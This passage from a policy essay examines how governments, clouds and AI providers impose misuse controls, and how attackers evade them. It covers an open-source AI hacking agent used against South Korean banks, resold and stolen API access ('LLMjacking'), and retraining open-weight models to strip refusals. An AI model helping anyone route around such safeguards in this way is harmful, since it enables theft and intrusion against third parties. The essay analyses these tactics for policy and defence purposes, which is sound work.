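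Even in an emergency, though, the government can usually state its reasons within a day or two and get an independent review of them soon afterwards. That didn't happen in June. The public first saw the letter on 16 June, when Bloomberg published it. Two days later, four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether weaker or freely available models had the same capability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the export-control statute's interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies. Kessler later told the House committee that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the review by several departments that applies to licences.

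Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law setting out this process could allow an immediate suspension for a few days, require the Commerce Department to show the company the evidence for the suspension within that time, and end the suspension automatically unless a court extended it. Customers who had done nothing wrong could then at least find out when a decision was due.

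### The view from London

The order also cut off America's allies. Gizmodo reports that President Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption. Britain has no frontier model of its own to switch to.

In July a House of Commons committee warned that Britain could have its access to AI "cut off at the whim of its partners" (Information Matters, *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4*, 2026). In August the British government ordered an urgent review. According to Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, officials would estimate what British firms lose if competitors abroad get a new model even a few weeks earlier, and examine whether foreign users of that model could exploit flaws in British systems before anyone fixed them. They expected to finish within weeks.

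In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed a similar "power to stop" among ten gaps in Britain's regulation of AI. The June episode is a good reason to write down the conditions for using such a power before anyone needs it.

### A request that nobody can appeal

Officials can often get a company to block something without giving an order. The main American case on this is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from unsuitable reading. The commission could not ban anything, but it sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done in response. One distributor stopped taking orders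 for the listed books and returned its copies, although adults could legally buy many of them.

The Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that it had only offered advice, because "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats". The commission had given the publishers no hearing before listing their books, and had arranged no court review of its choices. The commission had censored books without having to prove that any of them was illegal. In *Carlin*, the Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to the prosecutor who threatened Mountain Bell.

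The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurance in New York. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that after a school shooting she told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in their unrelated breaches of insurance law if they stopped insuring gun groups. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA.

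All nine justices held that the NRA could proceed with its claim. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade companies to leave it, but may not use the power of the office to punish the group's speech through those companies. Courts separate persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The Lloyd's meeting counted heavily because Vullo allegedly offered Lloyd's leniency if it dropped the NRA. But an appeals court later held that Vullo was personally immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

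These cases would help an AI company's customer only sometimes. Suppose an official hints that a cloud company will get its export licences faster if it drops the firm that sells the security-testing product. *Vullo* fits well if the official is angry about a report the firm published on flaws in a government system, but if the official simply thinks the product is dangerous, the firm will struggle to show that anyone punished its speech, even if the pressure was unfair. The firm also has to show that the pressure caused the refusal. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to federal pressure on social media companies because the users who sued could not adequately link the officials' demands to a future risk of having their own posts removed.

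AI companies have received several such requests. Spencer Fane reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at the government's request. Commerce cleared the models for public release twelve days later, on 9 July, according to Information Matters. IPPR's *Locked in* notes that the US has also asked AI companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them. There may be sensible reasons for both requests, but ordinary customers who lost twelve days of access to GPT-5.6 had no order to challenge.

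President Trump's executive order of 2 June invites developers to show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release, and disclaims any mandatory licence. A member of the House committee asked Kessler whether the government could make the next company cooperate. He replied that if developers ignore the order's procedure, his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models, and that developers are now aware of this. Kessler has regulatory power and mentioned consequences, two things courts look for when assessing coercion. But he was describing a general programme and wasn't trying to silence anyone, so a claim under *Vullo* would probably fail, though developers will still find it hard to treat the procedure as voluntary.

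### "Any lawful use"

In Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, the company imposed the restrictions. It had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025 and loosened its usual terms for national-security work, but it kept its prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered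 staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also bars contractors from using Claude on defence work.

Hegseth was asking one supplier, Anthropic, to accept something close to a carrier's duty to serve every lawful use. He had a reasonable democratic argument, since voters choose the government that runs the armed forces but don't choose Anthropic's managers. A commander also needs to know that a supplier won't object halfway through an operation. Anthropic's side is that a company may decline to sell something it thinks is dangerous, and that surveillance can be lawful only because legislators haven't yet considered what AI makes possible.

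The department could have respected both positions by buying a different model. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department instead used a rarely invoked security statute rather than winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. This had much larger consequences because other companies also had to stop using Claude on their defence contracts. Anthropic learned of the decision on 4 March but did not receive the formal determination until 19 March, according to its court brief (Anthropic, 2026).

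Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked one designation in March and found it unlawful in August. The judge held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it the hearing it was owed before the designation. Officials had considered invoking a law for companies essential to national defence, which is hard to reconcile with calling Anthropic a saboteur.

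The D.C. Circuit took the opposite view of the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation, and MeriTalk quotes the court comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges interfering with military supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a national-security risk. The two courts' rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company was considering further review.

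A government could use its buying power to weaken misuse controls. If it can label a supplier a security risk for keeping a restriction, other model providers have a reason to drop restrictions that officials dislike, including ones that protect people outside the military. A narrower rule would let the department choose its own suppliers freely but require independent evidence of a security threat before it could make contractors drop a supplier too.

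### Cloudflare's bad mood

Private companies at the infrastructure layer can also remove someone from much of the internet without involving a court. Cloudflare passes traffic between websites and their visitors and shields the sites from attacks that flood them with requests. A controversial site may be unable to stay online without this protection.

In August 2017, after a deadly far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and called his decision arbitrary. He said the tipping point was a claim by the site's operators that Cloudflare secretly supported them. He argued publicly that courts and legislatures, not infrastructure companies, have the legitimacy to decide what content to restrict, and that people should be able to know the rules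 in advance. His own decision illustrated the problem, since the site had been equally hateful the week before.

Five years later, campaigners urged Cloudflare to drop Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organised harassment, often of transgender people. On 31 August 2022 Cloudflare said it would not generally end security services over content, just as a telephone company doesn't cut off subscribers for saying awful things. The company said that after it dropped the Daily Stormer and another site, authoritarian governments had increasingly asked it to abandon human-rights groups, often quoting its own reasons. Three days later it blocked Kiwi Farms. Prince wrote that threats on the site had escalated within 48 hours into an immediate danger to human life, and that the police could not respond fast enough.

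The second decision is easier to defend than the first. Prince identified a specific danger that was getting worse, and he had tried to involve the police. But nobody outside the company checked the evidence beforehand, and customers can't rely much on a policy that lasts three days. Similarly, a cloud company that sees credible evidence of an attack on a hospital would be right to suspend the account, as long as it made the suspension temporary and let the customer answer soon afterwards. Closing the account because managers found the customer's business distasteful would be harder to justify.

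Competition only partly limits this power. A customer refused by one shop can usually go to another, but far fewer companies can protect a website from a large attack. The largest AI cloud companies also have few rivals, so their private rules are closer to public ones and should come with more of the safeguards that public rules carry.

### Rules with two motives

A company can use a safety rule to protect itself from competitors, or defend a commercial rule by calling it a safety measure. Windsurf lost its access to Claude for openly commercial reasons. Limits on distillation are harder to classify.

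Both Anthropic and OpenAI bar customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. These limits have a good safety reason, since a copied model may have much of the original's skill at finding software flaws without its classifiers or account checks. They also clearly serve the companies' commercial interests. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) summarises a Scientific American article in which Peter Hall observes that, despite the talk of security, the companies' clearest interest is in protecting their lead. One researcher told Hall that companies may be unable to catch cleverer copying attempts without invading everyone's privacy.

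A useful test is whether the rule would still make sense if the customer weren't a rival. Bans on opening thousands of accounts under false names and on extracting exploit-writing skills into a model without safeguards both pass. A ban on training a competing customer-service model fails, because such a model is no more dangerous when a competitor builds it than when anyone else does. A company may still have that rule, much as a newspaper may refuse to print a rival's advertisements. But it shouldn't enforce the rule under a legal exception for misuse, and a regulator shouldn't help it do so without separately considering the effect on competition.

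Enforcement also affects customers who aren't copying anything. A company that tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests may send it hundreds of thousands of systematic questions, and so may a competitor trying to copy it. If the provider can suspend both without explanation, it can make independent criticism of its models harder. The provider should at least let researchers register their work in advance.

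Anthropic's ban on cruelty to its own models has a different mix of motives. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports that the company prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards the models from 12 November. The ban applies only in extreme cases, and still allows ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether their interests matter for their own sake. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer.

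If Suleyman is right, the rule protects no one and isn't a misuse control in the ordinary sense of preventing harm to people. It may be an important one if the models can suffer. A company can reasonably adopt an easy precaution while it is unsure. Anthropic announced this one five weeks before it took effect, far more notice than its customers got in June. The main risk is that "needless" leaves a lot to the company's judgement. A user who insults a chatbot for hours could fairly ask which messages broke the rule, and a novelist might need to show that a cruel scene was fiction.

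The case for the rule depends on who imposes it. A person who dislikes Anthropic's view of its models can use another company's models. A cloud company that imposed the same view on every model it hosted would be settling a disputed moral question for thousands of other businesses, and would need a much better reason. A legislature would need even better evidence to make such a rule compulsory.

### Who receives an explanation?

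AI companies offer some review of their decisions. OpenAI's terms let users appeal if they believe the company suspended or closed their account by mistake, and Anthropic provides an appeal form for disabled accounts. These procedures require little of users, but in each case the company that closed the account also decides the appeal. A customer whose business depends on the model may need an answer within hours, so a promise of review without a deadline is not enough.

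The EU's Digital Services Act goes further. Any intermediary must describe in its terms how it restricts what customers provide, and must apply those restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately. A hosting company that removes a customer's material, or suspends the customer's account over it, must usually also give the customer a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts and the law or contract term the company relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how to challenge the decision.

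Online platforms, meaning hosts that spread their users' material to the public, have heavier duties unless they are small. They must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months and may not decide them by software alone. If the user is still dissatisfied, the platform must engage with a certified outside body, which can't impose a binding result. An ordinary cloud company must give reasons but doesn't have to offer this appeal, because it stores customers' material without publishing it.

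A model provider may owe neither, since it isn't clear that generating an answer counts as hosting. European lawmakers could extend both duties to model providers without requiring a full formal process for every refusal. A provider could give a one-line reason when a filter blocks a single prompt, and reserve a full statement and an independent appeal for account closures, which harm customers much more. It could leave out details of its detection methods, and delay the explanation if the police asked it to during an investigation.

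Even then, an explanation might not reach everyone who lost service. If a cloud company closed the testing firm's account because of one thief, it would owe the firm an explanation. The hospital's own tester is the firm's customer, not the cloud company's, and would have a right to an explanation or an appeal only if the firm's contract provided one.

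## How easily can each control be avoided?

When a company closes an honest tester's account by mistake, the tester has to appeal or go without, but a thief who loses an account can often get access another way. How hard that is depends on which layer imposes the control and how good the alternatives are.

### A way round every layer

| Control | A determined user's alternative | What still gets in the way |
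|---|---|---|
| Compute provider checks its customers | Another cloud company, perhaps abroad, or privately owned hardware | The price and scarcity of chips for very large jobs, but little for small ones |
| Model provider filters requests and vets accounts | An open-weight model, or stolen or resold access to a closed one | Open models are weaker, and the owner of a stolen account may notice |
| Any company checks identity | A false identity | A convincing one costs money and may leave a trail |
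| Deployer asks for proof of permission | A less careful deployer, or a free tool with no deployer | The user has to set up and run the tool |

Identity checks on cloud customers are much harder to avoid for someone training a powerful model than for someone using one. The thief's break-in would take one AI chip about ten minutes, so after a refusal the thief can rent a chip elsewhere or buy one. A developer who needs tens of thousands of connected chips for three months has very few alternatives. Ansari adds that developers can compress capable models until they run on consumer hardware, without a cloud company.

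Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its refusals. Controls outside the model, such as account checks and limits on use, still work after retraining, but only while another company hosts the model.

### Free software and a reseller

In late September and early October 2026, somebody broke into a series of South Korean financial companies. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. The security company CrowdStrike published its findings in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026).

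The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source tool for automated penetration testing that a Chinese engineer had put on the code-sharing site GitHub earlier in the year. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one they choose. It does roughly the same job as the commercial testing product in the hospital example, but no firm can ask its users for proof of permission. According to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), its GitHub page included an instruction not to use it against real online systems, but nobody was in a position to enforce this.

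Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, reports that ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and the commercial model Grok 4.6 in Claude Code sessions. Several news reports say that the attacker asked Claude where to sell the stolen data. But Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) points out that at least some of the Claude Code sessions ran on other companies' models, so it is unclear how many of the attacker's requests reached Anthropic's filters.

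CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller of API access. If so, DeepSeek's customer was the reseller, so even a perfect identity check would have identified only the reseller. The FCC has the same problem with companies that resell telephone numbers. The attacker also controlled at least two servers, one in Hong Kong. If the attacker rented them, the hosting companies may have had the most direct view of who was paying.

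On 8 October, the developer announced that ARTEX would become closed-source, with no more public versions or support, as The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026) reports. Honest testers lost their updates, but the change did not recall existing copies, so criminals could keep using theirs. Later that month, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a separate espionage campaign. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still considered ARTEX the predominant tool of its kind.

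### Someone else's account

The NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The post attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

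Some resellers steal the access they sell. In *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), Google's threat researchers and its security firm Mandiant describe criminals who take over a company's access to AI models and leave the company to pay. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) quotes their figures of over $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day and $1 million in total at some organisations. The victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia Pacific.

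*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic 2026) reports that one underground service offers unlimited use of supposedly leading models for about $60 a month, when a comparable legal subscription would cost $100 to $250. Avoiding a control can therefore cost less than complying with it, although the buyer gets a less reliable service. The underground service has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the theft and cancelled the keys, the codes that identify a customer to the API.

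Victims tend to notice large thefts when they see the bill. A supplier to this service made over 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which resulted in nearly $1 million in charges, or roughly $2 a call. At that price, a thief who needed 500 calls to attack a hospital would add about $1,000 to the victim's bill. A small firm would probably notice, but a company that already spends millions on AI might not.

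In October 2026 attackers also went after companies that store many customers' keys. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, count at least nine such platforms that disclosed security incidents that month, and had added three more by 3 November. In one case they studied, somebody used a key taken in one of these breaches to make about 800,000 calls through Amazon Bedrock in thirty hours, about 90% of which succeeded, before the owner secured the key.

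The same intruder tried models from several companies, and all of them worked except Claude Fable. Fable may have been unavailable because it had extra access conditions or because the key's owner had never turned it on. If the extra conditions were the reason, they limited what a thief could get from a valid key. That would be a good argument for requiring separate approval for the most capable models, even for customers the provider has already vetted.

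Identity checks are particularly weak against stolen access because the company the provider verified is real, and only the person using its account has changed. Stricter vetting probably also makes vetted accounts more valuable to steal. A provider can reduce this risk by accepting requests only from approved network addresses, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, and by watching for sudden changes in use.

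### How long does a closed model's lead last?

An API control matters most while people can't get the same ability from a model they run themselves. In December 2026, the best open-weight models, which were Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The lag in a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, may differ from the average.

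Suppose a closed model learns to find a new class of flaw in January, and an open-weight model can do the same in May. Controls on the closed model then keep the skill from most thieves for four months, though some may get it through stolen or resold access. If hospitals find and repair these flaws by April, most thieves get the skill too late to use it against them. If the repairs take until the following January, thieves have eight months to attack.

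The value of the delay therefore depends on how defenders use it, so overblocking is especially harmful during those four months. A filter that also blocks the hospital's own tester wastes the time it was meant to give defenders.

The lag is irrelevant to attacks that never needed the best model. The NCSC found no new weaknesses among those that attackers were exploiting with these tools, and the bank attacker did most of the work with DeepSeek. Tighter controls on the latest Claude or GPT model would probably have made little difference to these attacks. They matter more for abilities that have only just appeared. On 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. If open-weight models can't yet do the same, controls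 on the models that can will give defenders time before open-weight models catch up.

Each new closed model starts another such period. The control can stay in place for years, but the list of tasks it blocks should change as open-weight models catch up.

One response would be to restrict open-weight models themselves, but people who have already downloaded a model can keep it. Ansari also cites an argument that restricting access to these models without also controlling hardware merely moves the risk elsewhere.

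### "It can be avoided, so it is useless"

A control fails by this argument's standard if anyone gets round it. But it may still stop other people completely, and it can delay an attack, make it more expensive or leave evidence.

The people most likely to stop are those with little skill or only a passing interest. AI makes this group more important. After the bank attacks, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned that people can now hack with ease "even without specialized skills". Someone who depends on a model for the whole attack may not know what to do when it refuses. The counterargument is that free tools like ARTEX supply the missing skill, and finding one takes much less talent than breaking into a bank.

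Researchers have measured this kind of avoidance among people who watch pirated films. British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, another 19 sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh, Smith and Telang, 2020) compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them less or not at all. When providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, its users moved to other pirate sites and VPNs and did not increase their use of legal services. After the 2014 blocks, affected users pirated less and used legal subscription services 7 to 12% more, and the 2013 blocks had similar effects.

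An earlier paper on the 2014 blocks, *Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016), found that visits to the blocked sites fell by 90%, while affected users' total piracy fell by 22%. Most of the piracy therefore continued, but a reduction of that size is still useful.

A shutdown in Germany had a weaker effect. In June 2011 the authorities closed kino.to, then the country's most popular pirate streaming site. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018), in *Catch Me If You Can*, found that piracy dropped significantly but soon recovered as users moved to existing alternatives and new sites. The market was also more fragmented afterwards, so the next shutdown would have affected fewer users.

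The British results suggest that one AI provider's refusal does little if the others keep accepting the same requests. Several providers refusing together could have a much larger effect, at least on casual users. But film pirates could switch to a cheap, legal service that gave them nearly what they wanted, while a thief who wants patient records has no lawful substitute. The studies are therefore a better guide to the behavior of someone who tries a nudification app out of curiosity than to that of a professional criminal.

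A control that stops nobody may still help investigators. CrowdStrike identified a possible suspect from AI session records on the bank attacker's own servers. In one session, the user asked for a CV and gave an age, a university and a home town. Avis argues that an identity register for AI users would have done no better, because the attacker had left these records publicly accessible online.

This case suggests that investigators don't always need identity checks, but one careless attacker is a poor basis for a general rule. The next attacker may leave nothing exposed, and a provider's records could then be the only trail. Even in this case, the evidence left behind had not established who was responsible. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker's identity was unconfirmed, and a man who answered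 a telephone number from CrowdStrike's report told Reuters that he knew nothing about it.

### Who stays behind?

Once skilled offenders leave a service, its controls mainly affect honest customers and careless offenders. The filter in the earlier example catches 95 of 100 malicious requests and wrongly flags about 10,000 lawful ones, or about 105 for each malicious request it catches. If the people behind 80 of the malicious requests move to an open-weight model, the filter catches 19 of the remaining 20. It still flags about 10,000 lawful requests, which is now roughly 526 for each malicious request it catches.

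Honest users can't get around a mistaken refusal so easily. A hospital's tester may have to use a supplier the hospital has approved, and won't buy stolen access.

These figures don't prove that the provider should remove the filter. The offenders who left may be getting worse results from a weaker model, and they might return if the filter were removed. A provider can't tell from its own records whether it catches few offenders because the filter deters them or because they have found an equally good alternative. Evidence from attacks is more useful. If investigators keep finding open-weight models on attackers' servers, and those models are good enough for the job, the filter is probably preventing less misuse than the provider hopes.

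Offenders who move to stolen accounts also harm other people. Read and McCarthy cite reports that individual customers faced bills of hundreds or thousands of dollars after the October breaches. One of the platforms, Zeabur, announced it would shut down because of its incident. A model provider that counts only misuse on accounts it has refused or closed will miss this harm.

### Three checks and one stolen account

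Using controls at several layers helps most when a thief who gets past one is no more likely than anyone else to get past the next. Suppose 100 thieves try to attack hospitals, and the cloud company, the model provider and the deployer each run a check that would stop 70 of them. If the checks fail independently, the number who get past all three is:

100 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7

Now suppose 20 of the thieves have taken over accounts at approved security firms, and all three companies trust those accounts. These 20 pass every check. Each company still stops 70 of the 100, so each lets through ten of the other 80 thieves, or one in eight. If the checks fail independently for those 80, the total is:

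20 + 80 × ⅛ × ⅛ × ⅛ ≈ 20.2

About 20 thieves get through instead of three, although each check is as good on its own as before. A fourth check that relied on the same accounts would stop almost none of the 20. A check that didn't depend on the account, such as asking the hospital whether it had agreed to the test, might stop 70% of them, leaving six.

Controls can share other weaknesses. Two companies may buy the same identity-checking service, or a model provider may loosen its filter because the deployer says it has verified the user. And if 20 of the thieves run ARTEX with an open-weight model on their own computers, they avoid all three checks, and adding more checks to the route they've avoided wouldn't stop them.

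A thief must go through the hospital's own systems to reach the patient records, so the hospital's defences work whichever model, account or cloud the thief uses. The NCSC says ordinary good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen in these attacks. It also finds the current tools noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be quieter.
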